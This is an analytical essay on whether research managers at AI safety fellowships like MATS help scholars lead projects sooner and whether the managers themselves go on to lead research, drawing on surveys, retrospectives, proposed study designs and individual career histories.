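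MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier AI company and then did so. It thinks the three people without work are in that position partly because it didn't prepare them well enough for what comes after the programme. RMs sometimes encouraged scholars to make career plans, but MATS had no deliberate process for this. Scholars may have become better researchers with their RMs' help and still not led projects sooner, because they ran out of money or couldn't get a visa.

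Every scholar had an RM, so the retrospective can't show what would have happened without one. Some scholars were independent enough to need very little help, but they were presumably the most likely to do well anyway. Comparing them with scholars who had a lot of support could therefore make research management look harmful even if it helped.

### Whether support makes scholars dependent

Scholars might also become worse at leading because of research management. For months, Bridget reminds Ruth of deadlines, notices when her plan no longer fits her results, and tells her when it's time to ask for help. Then the fellowship ends. A scholar who had nobody to do this may have wasted more time during the programme but learned to do it herself. Kidd made a related point to Haimes about PhD students, some of whom have absent supervisors and work out how to do research anyway. (The ones who never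 work it out are less likely to end up in his stories.)

Some alumni of the spring 2024 extension asked MATS to continue providing mentoring, research management and career coaching after the extension. A scholar from the winter programme, who felt their research manager had helped them avoid burning out further, called it "crazy" that they didn't have one the rest of the time. MATS also lists moving from a supervised research programme to an industry job as a common difficulty for scholars who ended up without work.

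One extension scholar, Roman, gives the opposite impression. He credits his RM with helping him mature as a researcher, from "stupid/crackpot ideas to deeper understanding and solid results". If that's accurate, he learned to judge ideas better and would keep that ability after the meetings stopped. But MATS chose this quotation for its retrospective, and the words crediting the RM are in brackets, which suggests MATS added them for context.

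The two kinds of evidence don't conflict, because scholars can want an RM and still be able to work without one. The alumni also asked for mentoring and career coaching, so it's unclear how much they missed their RMs in particular. Roman came away believing he had learned something lasting, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens. Lynette Bye still has the best numbers on whether such help lasts. Her former coaching clients reported fewer extra productive hours than her current ones, but they did report some. If coaching had made them harmfully dependent, they should have reported being less productive than before they started.

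The risk probably depends on how an RM helps. Junior scholars in the extension were often unsure how to use their RMs, and MATS concluded that RMs should consider being more explicit or directive with them. This may be right for someone who has never had a manager. But a scholar ought to need less direction after a few months, and MATS doesn't report whether RMs gradually reduced their help.

Even a good programme doesn't reliably produce people who can run a project. Haimes, who also works with another fellowship provider, Apart Research, told Kidd about one or two MATS alumni who had strong technical skills but weren't rigorous enough in forming hypotheses, testing them and analysing the results. Kidd replied that mentors differ in how much of this they teach, and that people develop research taste mainly by practising on more ideas.

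Kidd's answer suggests how an RM might help a scholar lead projects sooner. If Bridget's questions get Ruth to drop a bad idea after a week instead of a month, Ruth can try more ideas in a year and should learn sooner how to choose good ones. This is the most plausible way for the support to have a lasting effect, but it works only if Ruth makes the choice herself and finds out whether it was right.

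### What mentors expected of their scholars

In the winter of 2023-24, mentors also judged what their scholars could probably achieve within a year "if they wanted to". Of the 56 scholars they assessed, mentors thought 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a new research organisation. Those nine are the 16% that MATS reports as potential founders.

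These forecasts are hard to prove wrong, because a scholar who founds nothing may not have wanted to. But the spring extension took its scholars from this cohort, so the follow-up offers a rough check. Mentors had thought that 41% of the cohort could get an offer from a company's safety team. Among the 18 people in the follow-up, MATS found no clear case of anyone who had aimed to join a frontier company and had done so. The year wasn't quite over, and some of the strongest scholars may have taken jobs without doing an extension. Even so, the mentors were probably too optimistic about the job market, though perhaps not about the scholars.

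Mentors' forecasts are weak evidence about the effect of RMs in any case. A mentor who believes Ruth could found an organisation may already have believed it when he picked her from hundreds of applicants.

### Where alumni are now

The best information about earlier scholars comes from a 2024 MATS survey of 72 alumni, 46% of those from the first four programmes, which all took place before MATS had research management. Of the 72, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they don't share our goals), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

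That 29% is close to the 33% in independent research after the spring extension, when everyone had an RM. The comparison is hardly fair, since some alumni in the survey had finished two years earlier and the extension scholars only a few months earlier. But there is no sign in it that research management sharply increased the share of people running their own projects.

In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. This is evidence that a fellowship can speed up publication, but not that it leads scholars to run their own projects sooner, and these alumni had no research managers.

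Marius Hobbhahn, the most famous leader to come out of MATS, also took part before it had RMs, so they had no role in whatever MATS did for his organisation, Apollo Research. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The 2024 survey contains a similar statement about Apollo from an alumnus of the first four programmes.

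Recent figures are less detailed. In the same call, MATS reported that around 10% of its 446 fellows had co-founded AI safety start-ups. In its later announcement for autumn 2026, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. Some of these alumni had an RM, but many didn't. Separate figures from MATS for the two groups could be informative, though the group without RMs came earlier, so its members have had longer to found organisations and entered a much smaller field.

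MATS doesn't publish how many of its alumni become team leads. Kidd told Haimes that the very best alumni now mentor for MATS or run teams at AI companies, but he didn't say how many. An archived copy of the programme's website gives one example, Joseph Bloom, the team lead at AISI, who took part in winter 2023-24, in the first main cohort with research management. He calls MATS the best way to learn quickly and build a network. He doesn't mention a research manager, and a few scholars in that cohort never met one.

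The nearest thing to a link between RMs and later careers is in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, the unsigned analysis of the late 2025 survey. Alumni could name ways in which MATS had helped them:

| How MATS helped | Alumni naming it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

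One-to-one support presumably includes research management, but also the older Scholar Support and perhaps the Community Manager. RMs may also have contributed to the other answers, for example by introducing a scholar to the right person or helping with the paper that strengthened a CV. Still, alumni who named their skills outnumbered those who named personal support from staff by more than two to one.

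The analysis is unreliable on other points. It reports that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but skills are at the top of its own list. Its table of outcomes by cohort counts all 18 respondents from one recent extension as working at a frontier AI company, and 94% of the same people as working at an AI safety organisation. Some jobs could fit both descriptions, but a coding error seems more likely. The table also includes only four people from the spring 2024 extension.

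*Where do AI safety fellows go?* looked at 647 profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships, including MATS and ERA. Around 80% still worked in AI safety, about the same as MATS reports for itself. The author calls this figure directional and estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. If it's roughly right, staying in the field doesn't depend much on which fellowship someone did, even though RMs do quite different jobs at different fellowships. The analysis doesn't record whether alumni lead anything. The author considers what fellows would have done without the fellowship the most valuable open question.

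Two of the 12 testimonials on ERA's *Alumni outcomes* credit a research manager. One fellow says advice from their research manager and others made them focus on getting their work in front of people at frontier companies. The other includes their research manager among the people whose connections were invaluable, and doubts they would have their current job without the fellowship. Both seem to describe real career help, but neither is about learning to direct research.

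### What else could explain the successes

Selection is the most obvious rival explanation. Kidd thinks selecting people well does more for MATS's impact than training them. If he is right, a cohort would contain many future leads even without RMs. When scholars were asked at the start of winter 2023-24 what they would most likely be doing without MATS, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor. By the definition of a project lead, those scholars would have been leading projects anyway, so MATS can't have helped them start sooner, though it may have helped them do it better.

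If scholars do come to lead their own projects sooner, their mentors are another likely reason. Rocket and colleagues call research under an experienced mentor crucial to developing research leads, and make no comparable claim about research management. A mentor can also recommend a scholar to an employer who knows the mentor's work, and that recommendation is usually more convincing than an RM's.

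Other scholars may also help someone come to lead projects. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship, and 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme. If Ruth starts an organisation in 2029 with someone she met at lunch, Bridget's support may not have contributed.

Funding also matters, because someone with a year's funding and no boss becomes a project lead more or less automatically. In spring 2024, scholars needed outside funding to join the extension, so the ones MATS followed up with had all persuaded a grantmaker to pay for their project.

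Selection probably explains more than any of the others, because it affects all of them. Strong applicants get better mentors, impress their peers and win grants. An RM could still make a difference. Bridget might help Ruth get more out of her mentor, for instance, or improve the research plan that gets her into the extension. But no published figure separates an RM's contribution from the other influences on a scholar, and Kidd told Haimes that it's hard to see what would have happened without MATS.

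### A study that could answer the question

MATS could randomly assign scholars to more or less support. Suppose Bridget has eight scholars. Four get a weekly meeting and an hour of follow-up work, and the other four get a short check-in every two weeks. Each RM would work with both groups, so differences in skill between RMs wouldn't distort the comparison. Every scholar gets some support, and anyone in serious trouble gets whatever help they need but stays in their original group for the analysis.

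Giving some streams an RM only halfway through, as suggested earlier, would be a poor test of what happens years later, because everyone would have had an RM by the end. It would be better for measuring gains during the programme.

Two and three years after the programme, someone who doesn't know which group a scholar was in would check whether the scholar has become a project lead or a team lead. They would also need to record when the scholar first became one, because if both groups had the same share of leads after three years, a count at that point wouldn't show if one group had got there a year earlier.

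Some of the data already exist. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes a tracker with 584 entries that records the papers and citations of alumni from winter 2023-24 onwards. But publications can't replace a count of scholars who lead their own projects. Publications depend on the mentor, the project and later opportunities, and the first author of a paper may have spent a year on someone else's idea.

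Another option is to compare scholars who had different RMs. MATS would have to assign scholars to RMs at random, instead of matching a scholar's needs to an RM's skills. The comparison could show whether some RMs produce more leads than others, but if all RMs helped equally, it would find no difference, however much they helped. Luck would also be a problem. If 30% of scholars typically become leads and Bridget has 24 scholars in a year, chance alone could easily give her anywhere from three to eleven leads.

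Without a lottery, researchers can try to make groups comparable statistically. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), Stavropoulou and Viney used propensity score weighting to study how research funding affected applicants to the UK's Medical Research Council. This method estimates each person's chance of getting funded from what is known about them, then weights people so that those who were funded resemble those who weren't.

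MATS could compare its scholars with rejected applicants in the same way. Kidd has written that many of the applicants MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, so there are suitable people for the comparison. But this would measure the effect of the whole fellowship, including the mentor, the stipend and the office. It would also rely on application data to account for talent, and in the three cohorts that *MATS fellow selection* examined, those data explained only 8% to 34% of the differences in mentors' evaluations. Some of the rest is noise in the evaluations, but some is probably ability that the application data don't capture.

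### Why one cohort is too small

The main obstacle to a lottery is the number of scholars. A common rule of thumb for comparing two equal groups is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of people needed in each group, p is the average share of people who become leads, and d is the difference between the groups. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of finding one where none exists.

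Suppose 30% of scholars with little support are leading a project after two years, close to the share of alumni in independent research. If more support raises this to 40%, the average p is 0.35 and the difference d is 0.1, so each group needs 364 people. The table shows other cases, using the 120 places MATS announced for summer 2026.

| Leads with less support | Leads with more support | Scholars needed in total | Cohorts of 120 |
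|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | About 125 | 1 |
| 30% | 50% | 192 | 2 |
| 30% | 40% | 728 | 6 |
| 10% | 15% | 1,400 | 12 |

A single cohort could therefore detect an effect only if extra meetings nearly doubled the number of project leads. That would be very surprising for support that the median scholar says helped them do 10% more work. A rise from 30% to 40% would be worthwhile, but detecting it would take six cohorts as large as the biggest MATS has announced. The last row is closer to what a study of founders or team leads would need, since about 10% of older alumni have co-founded a start-up.

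MATS now runs three fellowships a year, which makes such a study more feasible. With 120 scholars in each cohort, it would need about six cohorts, which would take two years. A study that began in January 2027 could have results three years after the last cohort, around the end of 2031. Researchers would have to find scholars through public records, because at the 2024 survey response rate of 46%, MATS would need nearly 1,600 scholars to get 728 replies. AI safety may look very different by 2031, so the results could come too late to be much use.

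Measuring scholars' impact would be harder than counting how many lead projects. In a comment on its summer 2023 programme, MATS found it plausible that the top one to five scholars account for most of the impact. If a cohort had five such scholars, a fair lottery would put at least four of them in the same group more than a third of the time, and that group would look far better whatever its RMs did.

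A more modest test, of whether scholars learn anything that lasts, would need only one cohort. Six months after the support ends, MATS could ask both groups to plan a new project without help, and have experienced researchers grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. Scores carry more information than a yes-or-no outcome, so about 64 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, a moderately large effect. If the scholars who had more support planned no better, it would be hard to argue that research management had taught them to lead, though it might still have helped them publish or find a job.

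## Whether research managers become research leads

After three years of coaching people like Ruth, Bridget might want a job like Karim's, directing other people's research and taking responsibility for the results. Her chances depend partly on what research management has taught her and what she could already do when she started.

### Who takes the job

In October 2026 MATS was hiring research managers to start the following January. It asked for a bachelor's degree in a technical subject or the social sciences, or equivalent experience. It also asked for two to five years' experience in any combination of management, research, policy and mentoring. A PhD was welcome but not required. The salary was $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London.

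Someone can therefore qualify without having done any research, and MATS has hired people from varied backgrounds. In November 2026, its team page listed 28 people as RMs. At least 11 had a doctorate, in subjects ranging from reinforcement learning to nanotechnology. One RM had spent seven years as a data analyst for a baseball team, another had spent ten years as an actuary, and a third had been an American diplomat for a decade.

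80,000 Hours reported in January 2026 that research manager jobs were hard to fill, because few people combine some knowledge of AI safety research with management experience and good interpersonal skills. It added that people who care about AI safety usually want to do research rather than manage other people's. It gave no figures for vacancies or applicants. When someone who had left technical research made a similar case online in 2025, readers asked for numbers. One suspected that jobs outside research might be just as competitive, because people without a technical background can apply for them.

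MATS has at least grown. In 2024, Rocket and colleagues expected to hire only three or four more RMs for the summer, but two and a half years later the team has 28 people. Recruiting actuaries and diplomats probably helped. One London RM got an offer about three months after an unsuccessful application, which also suggests that MATS needed people.

The shortage should make it easy for Bridget to find another job as a research manager, but that doesn't mean anyone would let her direct research. It may even keep her in the same role, since the employers who most want her experience want her to go on doing the same work.

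### The case for a three-month contract

A researcher who managed six groups at MARS argued in May 2026 that working briefly as an RM can speed up a research career. The argument is meant for technical researchers who have done some AI safety work but haven't found a full-time job. The researcher compared three months managing five research groups with three months as a junior member of one group, and assumed that the manager then goes back to research.

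Suppose Bridget had faced this choice before she joined MATS. As a manager, she would practise the skills she'd need to run her own group, such as setting priorities, dividing up work, keeping up morale and getting papers finished on time. This part of the argument is convincing, because junior researchers rarely organise anyone's work but their own. She would instead improve her technical skills and get to know one area well if she joined as a junior member.

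She would also see how five mentors run their groups and which mistakes recur, which would take her 15 months if she joined the groups one after another. But in a 40-hour week she could give each group at most eight hours, and she would hear about many of its decisions only afterwards. She might notice that the mentor who answers messages the same day gets more out of his group, but she is less likely to learn how he knew in week three that an experiment wasn't worth finishing.

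The former MARS manager thinks that having managed five teams, with three papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference or its workshops, would count strongly on a CV for a senior research job, a team lead post or a grant to start a group. It would help somewhat even for an ordinary research job. Another first-author paper may add less for someone who already has several. People with no first-author paper should probably get one before taking a contract. This exception is sensible, but it excludes many of the people the argument is meant for, because researchers without a job often don't have such a paper.

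Through the contract, Bridget would also meet five mentors and 15 to 20 junior researchers, some of whom will later work for organisations she might apply to. The mentors could write her references. As a junior member she would get to know only one mentor well, but he would have watched her do research for three months and might hire her. For someone who wants a research job soon, that one mentor could easily help more than five who remember her as organised and helpful.

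The last point in the argument is Kidd's view that AI safety is short of research managers, so a researcher may do more good by becoming one. The former MARS manager adds that this depends on how easily someone else could replace her in either role. A shortage would be a reason to take the job for the field's sake, but it isn't evidence that the job would help her lead research later.

After the contract, the former MARS manager took a research place on the PIBBSS fellowship and was considering a permanent move into research management, so this person's career doesn't show whether the role leads to research leadership. The argument is also deliberately one-sided, since its stated aim is to point out benefits that people overlook, and it says little about the advantages of doing research. It also doesn't apply to every RM job. Someone with a year of research experience may not have enough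 for MATS, so the short contracts at other fellowships are a more realistic option.

### What the job leaves out

Karim and Bridget do some of the same work each week. The table compares what he has to do with the practice she gets as an ordinary RM at MATS.

| What a team lead does | Practice an RM gets at MATS |
|---|---|
| Sets short-term goals | Every week, with each scholar |
| Finds out what is holding a project up | Every week |
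| Follows several projects at once | Constantly |
| Deals with conflict | When scholars or mentors fall out |
| Criticises plans and drafts | Often, but the scholar can ignore her |
| Chooses the research agenda | Very little |
| Hires researchers | Very little, since mentors choose their scholars |
| Divides money and computing power between projects | Very little |
| Answers for the results | None |

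Other fellowships would change some of the entries, especially ERA, where RMs help choose both the fellows and their projects.

Bridget's job gives her useful but limited practice for leading a team. Avery Griffin says in MATS's recruitment post that an RM has to juggle several project proposals while keeping track of several scholars and research directions. A team lead needs to do that too, but Bridget follows six projects without having to choose between them. If two of her scholars need the same computing time, she can help both ask for more, whereas Karim has to decide which of his researchers has the better idea and make the other wait.

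Setting goals is also a different task for a team lead. Bridget asks Ruth what she wants to finish by next Tuesday and whether that's realistic. Karim has to decide whether anyone should work on Ruth's question, perhaps with only a vague idea of what the alternatives would produce. Someone could be excellent at Bridget's task and have no experience of Karim's.

Bridget could get some of that experience without authority. In the second week of each cohort, she could write down which of her six projects she expects to produce a publishable result and why, then check at the end. With three cohorts, she would make 18 predictions a year, more than most mentors could make about their own scholars. She would learn how good her judgement is, but predicting that Ruth's idea will fail is easier than thinking of a better one.

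### Lost time, little authority and uncertain credit

Each month Bridget spends on other people's projects takes her away from her own. The former MARS manager accepts this and warns that people may also lose momentum and find managing others emotionally draining. The reply is that three months is a small part of a career, and that an extra paper matters less to someone who already has a few. That argument is reasonable for a short contract but much weaker for a salaried job, because after three years at MATS, Bridget may have no recent research to show an employer.

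AI may change how much this matters. The London RM who prefers the title "research coach" dislikes software engineering and thinks coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) are almost good enough to take it over. This person might one day do research with agents handling the programming. If that works, Bridget will lose less by being out of practice at programming, and her experience of judging plans will be worth more. But someone who expects AI systems to take over safety research soon may think the next few years are the wrong time to take a break from it.

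The objection that the job carries no authority is harder to answer. Defenders of the job can say that Bridget has to persuade people because she can't give them orders, and that good team leads also rely mostly on persuasion. Researchers often have other job offers, so they may leave a lead who relies on giving orders. But persuading Ruth to drop an experiment doesn't prepare Bridget for telling a researcher that his project is over when he still believes in it. She can get closer to that experience only by taking responsibility for something, such as a small project of her own or a fellow she supervises directly, as ERA has allowed its managers to do.

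Employers may also wonder how much credit Bridget deserves. If three of her scholars publish papers, the scholars did the research, their mentors supervised it, and they might have published without her. An employer who has never hired a research manager will find it hard to tell whether she kept those projects from failing or only scheduled meetings.

Co-authorship and letters from mentors can provide partial evidence of an RM's research ability. MATS says that some RMs have been credited as co-authors of conference papers they supported, which shows that they contributed to the research itself. A mentor's letter could be better evidence if it explained what Bridget noticed and what changed as a result. A name in the middle of an author list is much weaker evidence. Some employers already find it hard to tell after three months whether a scholar can work independently, and they have less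 evidence about the scholar's manager.

The claim about CVs in the argument for taking a contract may be right, but it's a researcher's guess about what employers want, and the argument doesn't include the opinion of anyone who hires research leads. A more cautious claim is that research management can strengthen the application of someone who has already shown they can do research. 80,000 Hours' short career profile *Research management* gives some support for this. It says that some research managers help set an organisation's strategy, but that these have usually been researchers before. The profile covers research management generally, not just in fellowships, and 80,000 Hours describes it as based on a shallow investigation.

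### Promotion inside MATS

MATS usually fills senior RM posts by promotion and rarely hires into them directly. A senior RM can earn up to $200,000 in Berkeley or £150,000 in London, which is $20,000 or £20,000 above the ordinary RM maximum. Someone already near the top of the ordinary range therefore wouldn't gain much money from promotion.

Promotion can be quick. Cameron Holmes joined MATS at the start of 2025 and was a senior RM within about a year. In *About my Job*, he describes weekly meetings with each RM he managed, who brought him their hardest questions about scholars and mentors. He also helped hire and train new RMs and wrote internal strategy memos.

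This fills some of the gaps in the table. A senior RM has to develop staff, decide how to divide work among them and deal with problems they can't solve. If one of Joel's RMs gives a scholar bad advice, Joel has to do more than suggest that she think it over. But the people who report to him support researchers, so he is learning to lead a very different kind of team from Karim's.

Former RMs have also moved into other senior jobs at MATS. According to the MATS team page, the chief of staff used to be an RM, and Keivan Navaie, formerly a senior RM in London, now leads the residency programme. Both already had senior experience. The chief of staff had spent a decade at Uber building and leading science and research teams, and Navaie is also a professor of AI at Lancaster University.

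Nate Delaney-Busch was a research manager at MATS, according to an earlier profile on its site, *Nate Delaney-Busch*, and by November 2026 he was interim scientific director. That title suggests some responsibility for research quality, although MATS's page doesn't describe his duties. Mentors still supervise the scholars' projects, so he probably doesn't direct those projects the way Karim directs his team's work. He has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and drove research programmes at medical start-ups before he joined MATS.

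### Where individual managers went

The people listed below all worked at a fellowship, either as research managers or in a related job running its research programme, and they or their employers have publicly described at least some of what they did next. A few also appear in MATS's retrospectives. The list would miss someone who left to work for a bank or who has no public profile, so it can show which careers are possible but not how common they are.

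| Kind of lead | Who comes closest | Why it's uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Project lead | Daniel Filan, Aris Richardson | Filan's later job may not have involved leading a project, and Richardson may never have been an RM at MATS |
| Team lead | Henry Sleight, Cameron Holmes | Other people supervise or set the direction of much of the research |
| Head of an organisation | Nobody | |
| Leader of research managers | Holmes, Filan, Navaie, Sleight, Morgan Simpson | Their titles fit, but the size of their teams isn't always public |

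Cameron Holmes worked in finance before MATS. According to his Effective Altruism Forum profile, he had been a director of product management. At MATS he managed interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, and helped the London team grow. He is now a research manager in the alignment team at AISI.

Holmes's new title is less senior, but the job may be much closer to Karim's. At AISI, an RM is a line manager, though the chief scientist leads the research. If that is true of Holmes's post, he now has authority over researchers that he didn't have over scholars at MATS. His time at MATS presumably helped him get the job, but his ten years in product management may have helped too, and AISI hasn't said which mattered more.

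Filan moved in the opposite direction, from managing researchers to a technical job. After a PhD in AI at Berkeley, he decided against a research career. He had most enjoyed being around researchers and talking about their work, which led him to MATS, where he became a senior RM. According to METR's *Daniel Filan*, he then worked on risk assessment as a member of technical staff at the non-profit, which tests how capable and dangerous AI systems are. He has since left METR.

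So working as a research manager doesn't prevent people from joining technical organisations later, at least if they have a PhD in the subject. It isn't clear whether Filan led a project at METR. He had already co-authored a scholar's paper and hosted a podcast where he interviewed AI safety researchers, so METR could judge him on much more than his work as a manager.

AI Safety Camp led to a grant that let Griffin leave another job to do research. Griffin then joined MATS as a scholar and later worked there as an RM. Griffin has since left MATS, but the recruitment post doesn't say what for. Rich, an RM in London, is also a former MATS scholar, and worked with Marius Hobbhahn on monitoring AI systems. Both cases show that a scholar can become an RM, which is different from showing that RMs become research leads.

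Henry Sleight is the best example of the work leading to research. He co-authored the MATS winter retrospective, and says in *Hi, I'm Henry!* that he led the 30-person London research programme. He had studied classics and philosophy at Oxford and helped found a project on global challenges. By 2025 he was managing the Anthropic Fellows Program for Constellation, a non-profit in Berkeley that supports AI safety researchers. He described this as supervising more than 15 projects at once. He had also contributed to several papers, including one on monitoring and controlling character traits in language models.

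Sleight (2025), in *Hiring*, calls a job like this "exactly the kind of role that helped me break into AI safety research". He was recruiting his own team of research programme managers, so he had a reason to make the job sound attractive. But he was describing his own career, and his public account gives no sign of an earlier technical research job that would explain how he got into AI safety research.

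But Constellation says he was also in its Astra Fellowship, where he worked under Ethan Perez on topics such as attacks that get around a model's safeguards. Constellation doesn't give dates, so it isn't clear how much of this came before his work at MATS. Research under Perez could have taught him much of what he needed to lead research, though his work with MATS's mentors at Anthropic might have helped him get into the fellowship.

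It's also unclear how much "supervising" involved. With 15 projects and a programme to run, Sleight can't have given each project much time, so his supervision sounds more like Bridget's contact with her scholars than Karim's with his researchers. He now works on special projects at Constellation. He has done research and managed it, but his public record doesn't show whether he chose a team's agenda and was responsible for the results.

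Morgan Simpson has moved up within research management. He held research fellowships, worked as an RM at ERA and became a senior RM at Pivotal. He now leads the design and running of research management across several programmes at Constellation. He has also continued to do research, co-authoring papers with an Oxford research group on AI governance.

Aris Richardson manages research programmes at Constellation while completing a PhD at RAND, an American policy research institute. Doctoral students usually lead at least one project, their own thesis. She previously did research at GovAI and ERA and programme work at MATS, though Constellation doesn't say that she was a research manager there. Her colleague Peter Wallich provides research management to fellows and, according to MIT's *Peter Wallich*, recently co-authored a paper arguing for earlier action on problems in AI safety. Both examples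 suggest that people can keep doing some research alongside this kind of job.

Nobody on the list founded or now heads an AI safety organisation. Some other people from MATS have senior posts, but they aren't clear examples of research managers who became leaders. Matthew Wearden, for instance, co-authored the winter retrospective and built up the London office. He is now interim head of growth and a director of MATS's UK company, but the team page doesn't say he was ever a research manager.

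### Research leads who became managers

Some people had already led research when they became research managers. Zohreh Shams led research at Leap Laboratories, a company that grew out of MATS, as its chief scientific officer. According to MATS's *Zohreh Shams*, she then became a senior research manager in London. Patryk Wielopolski, another London research manager, had led a team of research engineers at a data company, and Navaie was a professor.

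Other RMs had been researchers, though not necessarily team leads. MATS's *Ryan Carey* describes an RM who had studied causal models in AI safety at Oxford, and MATS's *Jonathan Michala* describes a senior RM with a doctorate in mathematics. Research experience should make RMs better at spotting a scholar's confident but bad answer. It also makes it harder to tell which skills they learned on the job.

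Shams has already led a research team, so leading another next year would not show that MATS had turned a coach into a research lead. People who had never directed research before becoming RMs are more informative. Sleight comes closest to this among the public examples, with the caveat about Perez. Holmes is also useful because he came from product management, but his authority at AISI may be mainly over people rather than the choice of research.

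Most of the careers on MATS's current team page are too recent to show whether research managers go on to lead research. If several managers like the actuary and the baseball analyst are directing technical research in five years, the job will look like much better preparation than it does now.

### Managers who don't want to lead research

However well the job prepares people for research leadership, few will become research leads if most of them want something else. Filan had already decided against a research career when he joined MATS. Griffin says being an RM is "all about the people". Jeffrey Heninger, who used to teach physics, describes the job as somewhere between researcher and teacher. The London RM who prefers the term "research coach" doesn't enjoy the process of research and likes learning about many areas without going deep into one.

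Some employers encourage this too, as CBAI does in its job advertisement. The same London RM tells applicants that wanting to help others matters most, and that wanting to do research is fine but unnecessary. If people who are desperate to run a research team don't apply or aren't hired, they can't later be among the successful former RMs.

Comparing the shares of RMs and former scholars who become research leads can be misleading if one group has more people who want to lead. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 RMs want to lead research and 10 of them eventually do, while 80 of 100 former scholars want to and 20 of them do. The RMs are half as likely as the scholars to become leads overall (10% against 20%), but twice as likely among those who wanted to (50% against 25%).

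That still wouldn't prove research management was the better preparation. The 20 ambitious RMs might all have had PhDs or already led a team. Selection can make the job look like worse preparation than it is, because many managers have other plans, or better, because some arrive with everything they need to lead research. We can't tell from the few public careers which effect is larger.

MATS could find out some of this with little effort by asking every new RM what job they hope to have in five years, and checking later. Asking at the start would be important because someone who failed to get a research job might honestly remember never having wanted one very much. MATS would also need to record whether each RM had led research before, so that it didn't count someone like Shams as a success for its training.

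People's aims can also change during the job. The former technical researcher who argued for roles outside research took a job running an AI safety group in Cambridge, planning to return to research after a year, but found running an organisation more enjoyable day to day. If research management has the same effect on Bridget, she might gain the skills to lead a team but become less interested in leading one. The opposite can also happen, as it did with Filan, who took a technical job after deciding that research wasn't for him.

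### Research management as a career

Some RMs find it a little odd to judge their role by how many of them become research leads. The London RM considers research management a good medium- or long-term career in itself, with a wide range of skills to improve and a close view of interesting research. This RM also thinks AI is changing work too fast for anyone to plan many years ahead, so where the job leads matters less.

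Leaving MATS was one of the toughest choices of Holmes's life, but he left for another job in research management. Simpson has made a career of research management at three organisations. For people like them, becoming a better RM is a goal in itself, not a fallback for those who don't follow Karim's path. The 80,000 Hours career profile takes a similar view. It recommends research management to people who are an especially good fit and compares its value to that of other jobs that help researchers do more.

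The field also loses something when a good RM leaves. If Bridget is unusually good at getting scholars out of trouble, the scholars she supports each year (six, or 18 if MATS gives her a new group every cohort) may gain more from her staying than a research team would from having her as a slightly inexperienced lead. This depends on how easily MATS could replace her, and the reported shortage suggests this might not be easy.

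But Bridget may want to direct research even if she is needed where she is. She would do well to get a first-author paper before she starts, if she can. She could then choose a fellowship where managers help to pick projects or supervise fellows directly, and ask mentors to describe her contributions in writing. A promotion to senior RM would teach her to manage staff. Before she spends several years working towards one, though, she should ask a few people in Karim's position whether they would hire someone with that experience to lead a research team.
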